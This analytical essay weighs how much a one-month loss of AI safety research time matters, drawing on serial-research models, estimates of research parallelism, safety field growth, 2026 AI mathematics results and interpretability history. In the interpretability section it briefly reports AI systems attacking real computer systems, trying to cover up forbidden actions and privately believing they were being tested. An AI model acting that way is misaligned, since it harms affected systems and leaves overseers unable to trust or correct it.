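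An uncertain deadline also means that the expected harm grows gradually with the size of the shift. Even if the chain takes exactly 25 years, moving AGI one month earlier matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the month just after the chain ended. If AGI had a 3 percent chance of arriving in the year after the chain ended, spread evenly over the months, the shift would raise the chance that AGI arrives too soon by 0.25 percentage points. Someone who is almost certain that AGI will come within ten years should put this increase near zero.

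Once L is uncertain, the trade that Soares rejected can be a good one. Suppose researchers have an 80 percent chance of finishing the parallel work, independent of whether they finish the chain. If L is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 years and AGI is 26 years away, they have a 65 percent chance of finishing the chain in time and a 52 percent chance of finishing both. A project that uses up two of those years but guarantees the parallel work would raise their overall chance of success to 60 percent. The project would break even if it raised the chance of finishing the parallel work to about 87 percent. Soares's conclusion therefore depends both on the length of the chain and on his belief that other people will do the parallel work anyway.

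Adding researchers doesn't necessarily reduce the harm from losing a month. For the approaches that need between 20 and 40 years, losing a month when the deadline is 24 years away lowers the chance of success by 0.42 percentage points with one researcher and 0.85 with four, because any of the four might have been about to finish. When the deadline is 30 years away, the loss is still 0.42 points with one researcher but only 0.21 with four, since it is 94 percent likely that at least one of them will already have succeeded.

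A serial chain also changes the value of early months, including Christiano's lost week of 2018. If the few people working on the risk in 2018 had already begun a chain that extra people couldn't shorten, the size of the field wouldn't matter, and losing a week then would be as bad as losing one later. The low value Christiano gave that week would still hold if the important chain couldn't begin until stronger models existed.

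### A theory of minds or a series of good-enough methods

Any estimate of L depends on what researchers have to achieve. Soares and Yudkowsky expected them to need a good theory of how minds pursue goals before anyone builds a very powerful mind. In the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano said he had once believed that an AI system would have to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He now thought it might be enough for the system to respect people's short-term preferences, keep them informed and leave them able to correct its course. Researchers might reach this more modest goal without settling every question about human values.

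Other fields have managed without a complete theory. Widely used encryption depends on factoring large numbers being hard, which nobody has proved. A commenter gave this example under Bensinger (2019), *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, which reproduces another part of the same conversation. The commenter also couldn't think of any grand theory that had been useful in computer security, and thought that AI safety might similarly depend on getting the details right.

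The methods Christiano favours in that conversation show how such work might proceed. In adversarial training, an opponent looks for situations in which a system would fail badly, and developers train the system to handle them. Because the opponent will never find every such situation, researchers also work on verification, which aims to establish how a system behaves across a range of situations without testing each one. Verification has limits too, and researchers can start working on them before anyone has a complete solution.

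Defenders of Soares's view denied that they were asking for perfection. One wrote that proving that a system is aligned isn't a realistic aim, and that avoiding extinction would be enough. He wanted theory because he thought researchers didn't yet know what a workable method would involve.

Using a series of good-enough methods still takes serial time, but it divides the long chain into shorter ones. A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay described how researchers could align current systems, use them to develop methods for the next generation, and repeat this as long as the methods stay ahead of the systems. How a time shift is distributed across generations can then matter more than its total length. For example, if each generation lasts twelve months and needs nine months of safety work, a twelve-month shift spread evenly over six generations leaves ten months in each, which is enough. A four-month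 shift that falls on a single generation leaves only eight months, so the work isn't ready in time.

On this view, general acceleration may do little harm. Christiano said that if all AI work, including safety, went 20 percent faster, the long-term effect would be roughly neutral, because everything would happen sooner. He still put the risk that humanity would lose most of the value of its future at tens of percent. Bensinger replied that he would count such a speed-up as bad news. If safety work does go 20 percent faster, a nine-month task takes seven and a half months, and the twelve-month generation shrinks to ten. But if the task is one person's long attempt to find a new concept, money and extra staff may not speed it up.

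The main objection to relying on a series of methods is that one generation of AI may be too different from the last. Soares expected AI systems to become much more capable in many areas at once, while the methods that had kept earlier systems aligned stopped working. Researchers would then need a new understanding when they had the least time to find it. His critics expected slower and smoother progress, with years between AI at the level of an ordinary person and AI far beyond the best scientists.

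Experience so far gives some support to the critics. Developers used RLHF on early language models and kept using it as the models became far more capable. But RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's answers, so its record is weaker evidence about systems whose work nobody can check. If even one generation requires a new theory, the time that step takes could decide the outcome, though AI systems that can do mathematics might shorten it. Losing a month today could leave researchers without enough time if they had to begin work on the theory many years ahead, but it would matter little if they began only when that generation arrived.

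## How much faster research goes with more researchers

A chain of research steps that adding people can't shorten is an extreme case. Economists who study innovation usually assume instead that each extra researcher speeds up the work, but by less than the one before. Their equation for this, the idea-production function, can be used to estimate how many extra researchers would make up for a lost month.

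### The idea-production function

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. I is the research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among people who work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they speed up progress by less than that, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0, extra researchers make no difference.

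Over a period short enough to ignore β, multiplying the staff by k multiplies the research rate by k^λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies output by 1.41, and quadrupling it doubles output, which halves the time a given piece of work takes. The last column of the table shows how much a team would have to grow to do twelve months' work in eleven.

| λ | Output with twice the staff | Staff needed to halve the time | Extra staff needed to make up one month in twelve |
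|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 2 times | 9% |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.5 times | 12% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 times | 3.2 times | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times | 19% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 10 times | 34% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | about 1,000 times | 139% |

Cook's guess that doubling safety spending yields 23 percent more research corresponds to a λ of 0.3. At that value, a field could still make up for one lost month by growing by a third, but it would need ten times the staff to make up for losing half the available time.

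If λ is constant and above zero, the equation implies that a large enough team can finish any project in any amount of time, however short. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers they hire, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once, which rises as people develop better tools for dividing work and combining the results. The ceiling in Soares's toy model is very low, since a fifth person doesn't speed up the four long pieces.

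### Where the estimates come from

Most older estimates of λ rely on patents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, a 2022 paper, collects earlier studies, most of which relate research spending to the number of patents. Their values run from 0.10 to 0.56, so doubling research effort would raise output by 7 to 47 percent. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, also found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. But a change in patent law can alter the number of patents without changing how much research anyone does.

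Recent models of AI-driven research assume higher values. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, then halves it to 0.3 because it assumes that researchers' thinking accounts for only half of software progress and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. It considers a range of 0.15 to 0.6. In this model, thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think thirty times as fast make progress 5.5 times as fast. Faster thinking helps more because it shortens each chain of thought, while extra researchers can only work on other chains in parallel.

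*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75. With that value, crowding accounts for some of the historical decline in output per researcher, so less of it comes from ideas getting harder to find, and the estimate of β falls to 2.4. A different λ could therefore fit the same history if paired with a different β.

Many studies avoid this problem by estimating only the ratio λ/β, which determines whether automated research would keep accelerating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts it at about 0.83 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. That ratio could mean a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.6, or a λ of 0.25 and a β of 0.3. Doubling the effort would raise the rate of progress by 41 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second.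 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the same limitation. Technology has no natural unit, so the data determine λ only in combination with other exponents.

None of these estimates concerns alignment. An estimate for alignment would require a measure of progress comparable to the playing strength of a chess program, and no such measure exists. Counting papers wouldn't work, because two papers with the same finding count as two, and λ is supposed to capture duplication. Research effort is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of the people in a new field can grow much faster than a broad count that includes neighbouring fields, and the two lead to different estimates. Even in better-documented fields, they often found that no measure of research effort significantly improved the equation's fit to the data. They could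 not rule out a λ of zero, although they took this as a sign that research effort is hard to measure.

Counting researchers also treats them as interchangeable. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If alignment depends on a few people with rare abilities, as Soares believes, the number of people in the field is a poor measure of its effective size.

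An experiment could measure λ more directly. Trammell thinks the limits on dividing research have barely been studied, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Early evidence suggests that copies of one agent duplicate a lot of work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) reports that, as of March, an agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labour, but running it twice did not produce two weeks' worth. A similar experiment on alignment would still need a way to score the results.

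### Why a low lambda is not enough

Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth requires alignment to have a lower λ than capabilities research, not just a low λ. Suppose that, with today's resources, researchers would solve alignment in 30 years and dangerous AI would arrive in 35. Growth then gives both fields four times the resources.

| λ for alignment | λ for capabilities | Alignment solved after | Dangerous AI arrives after |
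|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 years | 17.5 years |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 21 years | 25 years |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 21 years | 17.5 years |

If the two values are equal, however low, both dates move closer by the same proportion and alignment still comes first. The order changes only in the last row, where capabilities researchers make better use of the extra resources than alignment researchers do.

Nobody has measured this difference. Epoch AI estimates that λ/β is about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, while its median estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are above 1. The gap could come from a higher λ, meaning that AI research makes unusually good use of extra effort, or equally from a lower β. Much alignment research also consists of experiments on software, so it may share whatever advantage AI research has.

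The size of each field could even reverse the difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later arrivals with work that is harder to share. Alignment has far fewer researchers than capabilities, so it may have more easily divided work left. A newcomer might therefore add proportionally more to alignment, even if its deepest problems are more serial.

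This comparison matters much less when a single company's discovery brings the deadline forward. The discovery gives alignment researchers no extra resources, so the number of additional researchers needed to make up the lost month depends on λ for alignment research. If that λ is low, making up the month takes many more researchers, whatever λ is for capabilities research.

### What happened in mathematics in 2026

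Soares took his main examples of serial work from mathematics and physics, where he thought a deep theory could take decades. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. One, open for about 90 years, was whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

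OpenAI launched the agents on 1 September and gave separate groups different versions of the problem, along with some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Staff then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents onto it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars".

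The work was still partly serial, because the agents used the Euler solution as a starting point for the harder Navier–Stokes problem, but each step took a few days at most. This was partly due to the number of agents and partly due to how fast each one worked. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, while solving Navier–Stokes. That averages 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, for each of the 10,000 agents. A person talking without a break for 88 hours would say about 800,000 words.

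The 88 hours did not cover all the research that led to the result, and people disagree about how much OpenAI owed to earlier work. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. It later realized that the rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled Navier–Stokes after learning of the method the two were using, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

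Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on other people's work too. Buckmaster credited the basic idea of using an outside force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for several years. Even if OpenAI learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge only that a solution might exist, that was a reason to spend millions of dollars looking for one. The agents may thus have finished in four days work that people had started years earlier.

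djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems and people who relied heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's internal Claude models. Nobody can estimate λ from these results, because AI systems differ from human mathematicians in speed and ability as well as in number.

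Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Most of the solutions, which OpenAI released in October, did not need thousands of agents. Some of the results build on others. For example, the proof in a paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. Human mathematicians would normally have had to wait for somebody to publish those two first.

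Still, the model failed on about nine problems in ten. Mathematics benefits from whichever problems get solved, so it makes sense to try thousands at once. But alignment researchers may need the answer to one particular question, and solving 372 others would not necessarily help.

### Proving a statement and finding the right one

These results are strong evidence that theoretical work doesn't have to take decades just because it took people decades. AI systems can shorten a long chain of human research, at least when somebody has stated the problem exactly and a computer can check the answer. This matters for Yudkowsky's version of the argument because he expected the theory of stable self-improvement to be mathematical. If researchers could write down exactly what such a theory has to prove, AI systems might find the proof in days.

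Soares's serial work consists largely of finding the right concepts, which has to happen before anyone can write down a theorem to prove. Mathematicians do this work too. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem that takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. A proof checker can confirm those pages, but it can't check whether the definitions describe what mathematicians care about. Alignment researchers could similarly prove that an AI system keeps its goals while defining "goal" in a way that fits no system anyone would build.

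Mathematicians' reactions suggest that some of the new proofs use existing concepts in surprising ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that had relied on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Alignment might benefit from the same ability if the concepts it needs already exist in other fields. If they don't, these examples are little evidence of how quickly AI systems could find them.

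Mathematics also has an advantage over empirical alignment research, because a proof requires no experiments. As Trammell notes, training an AI model involves calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Buying more chips lets researchers train more models at the same time, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten a single run. If a training run takes a month and the next experiment depends on its result, 10,000 agents can plan that experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for the run to finish.

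## Growth of the safety field and the value of early months

Roughly six to fourteen times as much labour now goes into technical AI safety each month as in 2018. Christiano was thinking of this kind of difference when he put a low value on a lost week of 2018. But research output grows more slowly than the number of researchers, and a few early projects may have influenced much of what came later.

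### How many people work on safety

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety is McAleese (2025), *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese listed the organizations in the field and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The estimates, which are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications, total about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

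The number for 2018 is much less certain. McAleese's graphs show each organization at its current size in every year since it was founded, which overstates the field's early size. The technical organizations on the list that existed by 2018 recently had 134 FTEs in total. If each began with one person and grew steadily, they had about 53 in 2018. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, estimated about 30 in 2017, so the lower figure is probably closer.

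McAleese's model has technical staff growing by 21 percent a year. Extending that to December 2026 gives about 760.

| Date | Technical researcher-months in one calendar month | The same in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 to 130 | 4 to 11 |
| 2022 | 300 | 25 |
| 2025 | 600 | 50 |
| December 2026 (extrapolated) | 760 | 63 |

The recent figures are probably too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising as more organizations are discovered, and suggested that the true 2025 number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the rise. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 FTEs work on that branch of interpretability alone, while the organizations McAleese lists under interpretability have about 120 in total. *Safety Research & Resources*,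 an online overview, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of several thousand people, which includes many researchers at universities and AI companies. If McAleese's count misses a similar share of people every year, though, the growth rate is still about right.

Funding figures are scarcer. *Field Building Analysis*, from the same online collection, puts philanthropic funding for 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. This range excludes what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

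### What a week in 2018 was worth

By these counts, researchers did 1 to 2.5 researcher-years of technical work per week in 2018, and now do about 15. But Christiano's argument requires a difference in useful research, not just in hours. If λ is 0.5, six to fourteen times as many researchers produce 2.4 to 3.8 times as much research. With Cook's value of 0.3, they produce 1.7 to 2.2 times as much. Growth in the number of researchers therefore makes a week now worth perhaps two to four weeks in 2018.

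Christiano believes the difference is larger. In a 2023 comment, he guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. He expected safety research to become much more useful once people could study systems that actually posed risks, and he thought it fairly likely that he would eventually conclude that really good safety work only started once such systems existed. A week now would be worth ten weeks of 2018 only if each researcher's work were three to six times as useful as it was then, on top of the growth in the number of researchers.

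He added that the average gap might be smaller than ten to one. The average matters because a lost week removes a share of all the work under way, including any rare project that turns out to be very valuable.

### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

The philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar guess nine years earlier. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he thought it quite plausible that early research on a specific risk had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He attributed this to "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may find that a different risk was more important, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. People who start later may also have better tools.

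Ord thought that other kinds of work are best done early. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it gains more from finding out in its second year than in its tenth. Skills and good management are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. An hour spent persuading others to join, some of whom then recruit more people, might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord guessed that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value.

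The two guesses make an early month hard to value. If both are relative to research done later, the value of an early hour depends on how early labour was divided. With 90 percent in specific research and 10 percent in growth and direction, an average early hour was worth about 1.1 later hours, because the small share of very valuable work made up for the rest. With only 2 percent in growth and direction, it was worth about 0.3 later hours.

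Recruitment also affects which months a time shift removes. Suppose the field has 760 researchers today and grows 21 percent a year, entirely through their recruiting and training others, and the deadline is five years away. The field will have about 1,970 researchers by the last month. If AI development now jumps ahead by a month, the field loses a month of work and a month of recruiting, so it is 1.6 percent smaller at every later stage of AI development. Together these losses come to about 1,970 researcher-months, the same as losing the last month, which is the calendar case. At a λ of 0.5, though, 1,970 people do only 1.6 times as much research in a month as 760 do.

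Ord was least sure about serial depth. He compared deep research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next, and he agreed that some of it should begin early. But the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, compared with the 25 years needed in Soares's toy model.

Ord later added an argument from Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific research early as a hedge. If the danger comes sooner than expected, researchers will have done less by then, so each extra piece of work will matter more. For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI becomes dangerous in 5 years, when researchers will have done 100 units of work, and an 80 percent chance that it takes 20 years, when they will have done 1,000. Suppose also that an extra unit helps ten times as much in the early case. A unit done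 today has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. A unit done ten years from now has an expected value of only 0.8, because it comes too late to help in the early case.

In this example, hedging makes the early unit 3.5 times as valuable as the later one. If nearsightedness cuts the early unit's value to a tenth, it is worth about a third as much as the later unit. Someone who gives early danger a 60 percent chance would value the early unit at 6.4 and the later one at 0.4, and would prefer the early unit even after dividing its value by ten.

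When Ord wrote, surveys of AI experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on growing the field and setting its direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. For someone who expects dangerous AI within five years, the time for that research has already come, so Ord's argument gives them little reason to treat the present months as of low value.

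### What makes the field grow

The capability case applies if the safety field grew because AI became more impressive, and the calendar case applies if its growth depended on people having time to study and build institutions.

The founding dates on McAleese's list give some evidence. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

| Organizations on the list | Started 2019–2020 | Started 2021–2022 | Started 2023–2024 |
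|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 3 | 23 | 25 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 5 | 6 | 18 |

Almost all of the jump in technical organizations happened before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain it. ChatGPT probably explains much of the growth in policy work, since the new organizations include government bodies such as the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. The earlier jump may have been a reaction to GPT-3, but philanthropic funding was also rising at the time. The founding dates can't show which mattered more, or when older organizations hired more staff.

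Alarming models may make more people want to work on safety, but those people need time to become useful. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for newcomers, notes that training programmes run once or twice a year and accept applications for only a short period. Someone who becomes worried just after applications close may have to wait months to apply. Juniors also need supervisors with experience, which takes years to gain.

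Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and wanted to become many times larger, but could not find enough people. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that summarized the interview, reported that METR offered salaries of up to $503,000. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help, yet it had 35 staff, only four more than McAleese had counted the year before.

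The cost of training people also suggests that money isn't the main limit. *Field Building Analysis* puts the cost of moving one person into a safety career at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme. At the higher figure, a tenth of the philanthropic money for 2024 would pay for about 300 people a year, but by McAleese's growth rate the technical field gained only a little over 100.

Attention and funding therefore seem to follow AI progress fairly closely, while the supply of experienced researchers depends more on how much time has passed. That puts the loss from an early acceleration somewhere between the two cases. If the deadline is within two years, the difference between the cases is small. Growing at 21 percent a year, the field would be less than 50 percent larger by then, and at a λ of 0.5 it would do only about 20 percent more research per month.

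### Early work in hindsight

RLHF is the best-known early alignment method that developers still use. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano dates his first post on the approach to 2015. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgments. A 2017 experiment at OpenAI went surprisingly well. He then hoped to have it working on language models in the first half of 2018, but the team did not finish its first such project until 2019.

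The team spent some of that time waiting for better technology. In mid-2017, Christiano and Radford tried the method on an older type of language model, and the results were not promising enough to pursue on a larger scale. Losing a month in 2016 might have set RLHF back very little if better language models had also arrived a month sooner. The team also had to build a lot of software for working with large models, which took people's time however good the technology was. Christiano says his schedules were about two and a half times too optimistic.

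RLHF also made some other early work less useful. According to Christiano, many older alignment projects addressed parts of the problem that RLHF solves, and would have been necessary only if training on human judgments had needed far too much data. This is the kind of waste Ord expected. But nobody could know which projects to drop until someone tried RLHF, so the 2017 experiment was valuable for setting direction as well as for the method itself. Its value is smaller if others would soon have tried the same thing, which Christiano thought became increasingly likely over time.

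The theoretical work that Yudkowsky and Soares considered most important has shrunk. McAleese lists MIRI's technical research as ending in 2024, the year MIRI appears on the list of advocacy organizations. Three other groups that McAleese lists work on "agent foundations", the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Together they have eight FTEs, a little over 1 percent of the technical field. The theory has had little visible influence on how developers train models today, which suggests that losing a month of work on it in 2015 did little harm. Soares could reply that the field gave up on the theory because time was running out, and that this is the harm he warned about.

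Some early work on setting direction seems to have held up better. In 2019, Carlsmith joined a new team at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, that investigated how much the funder should worry about advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls that the team's hypotheses were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad," and he thinks this focus was prescient. He is judging his own team, but AI has advanced quickly since 2019, and a funder that had ignored that possibility would have had less time to fund other work.

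### Interpretability research close to the deadline

Interpretability shows how hard it can be to tell which early work will matter. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah were studying an image-recognition network when they found that a car detector seemed to spread into a group of neurons that detected dogs. They took this as a sign of superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Much of the field came to believe that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpreted, and researchers trained additional networks to separate them.

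In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. He found that no later part of the network used the supposed hidden car signal. When he trained the same kind of network with ordinary design improvements, at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also gives a preliminary estimate that about 90 percent of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately.

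In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons are useful for safety work. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years untangling networks that were mostly readable already. An ordinary month of that work was probably worth less than one would expect from the number of people doing it. A month spent rechecking the original example could have saved much of the effort. Capabilities research also helped, because developers had changed the design of networks to help their deeper layers learn, which unintentionally made the neurons easier to interpret.

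Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on 3 December, Jack Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by the end of 2025, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

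When a deadline is near, bringing it forward by even a few months can end a long project. Suppose a full explanation of neural networks needs another 36 months of work and the deadline is 40 months away. If the deadline becomes six months earlier, the team can no longer finish and should switch to something shorter immediately. It still has 34 months, but it has to spend them on projects it had considered less valuable. The loss is the difference between what the full explanation would have achieved and what the shorter projects achieve, which may be far more or far less than the value of six months of average research.

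Anthropic's decision is only partial evidence of this effect, because Lindsey gives reasons that don't depend on a deadline. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of its mistakes and schemes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". A full explanation had proved difficult, so the team might have changed course even with plenty of time.

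More capable models have also made short projects more productive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that trains one copy of a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. A second copy has to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, which rewards descriptions that carry enough information. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In 2018, no language model could write such descriptions, so an extra month then would not have produced this tool.

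This supports Christiano's view that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. But choosing research for its quick results can mean missing important discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that such discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the two teams turned away from fully explaining neural networks just as it was becoming easier.

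## AI-assisted alignment research and the case that early months are cheap

AI systems can already do some alignment research. If they get much better at it before the deadline, the last months may produce more safety research than all the earlier months combined, in which case losing a month today would hardly matter. If AI multiplies the rate of safety research by a factor of m, one month with AI assistance produces as much safety research as m months without it.

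### How a later speed-up makes early months cheap

In the 60-unit example, m was 3, so research ran for 24 months at 1 unit a month and then 12 months at 3. The table below keeps the same calendar and changes m. Its last column assumes that nobody knows even roughly how much research safety requires. The requirement could be anything from 10 to 10,000 units, with every doubling equally likely, so it is as likely to lie between 20 and 40 units as between 2,000 and 4,000.

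| m | Total research | Share lost with one early month | Fall in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 units | 2.8% | 0.41 points |
| 3 | 60 units | 1.7% | 0.24 points |
| 10 | 144 units | 0.7% | 0.10 points |
| 100 | 1,224 units | 0.08% | 0.01 points |

The lost month contains one unit of research in every row. Losing it reduces the chance of success less in the lower rows, because researchers who will produce 1,224 units are unlikely to fail for lack of one more. This result depends on wide uncertainty about how much research safety requires. If people were sure that safety takes between 1,200 and 1,250 units, losing one unit would reduce the chance of success by 2 percentage points even with an m of 100.

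As in the capability case, an acceleration that happens before the AI help arrives removes only months of slower, unassisted research. With an m of 10, losing three assisted days means losing as much research as we would do in a month today.

AI help with alignment research also has to arrive before a catastrophe to be useful, and the models that could help most may be the first ones able to cause one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, allows that safety research may become more productive as AI improves, but points out that waiting for this leaves the earlier models less protected.

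The speedup, m, must also cover the work that matters. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of that work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 20. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so m is about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so m could not exceed 5.

AI is better suited to some kinds of alignment work than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments, conceptual work on what alignment should aim for, and making a particular AI system more aligned. He thinks today's AI is best suited to running experiments. He counts designing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models, as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of an experimental project. LessWrong user frmsaul argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026)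 that giving AI the tasks with an easily checked numerical score would still free people to decide which scores are worth improving.

Finally, the assisted stage has to last long enough. If m is 10 but there is only one assisted month, the total is 34 units, and an early month is again almost 3 percent of it. The stage could be short because AI also speeds up capabilities research. METR examined this speedup from inside Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

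### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents carry out an alignment project with little human help. The agents worked on a problem that resembles one people may face later, when they have to supervise an AI system smarter than themselves.

The experiment used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the smarter system. The small model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. The larger model, the student, learns from those labels. It may simply copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to do better than its teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and they score it by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

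PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the student achieves when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 percent of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

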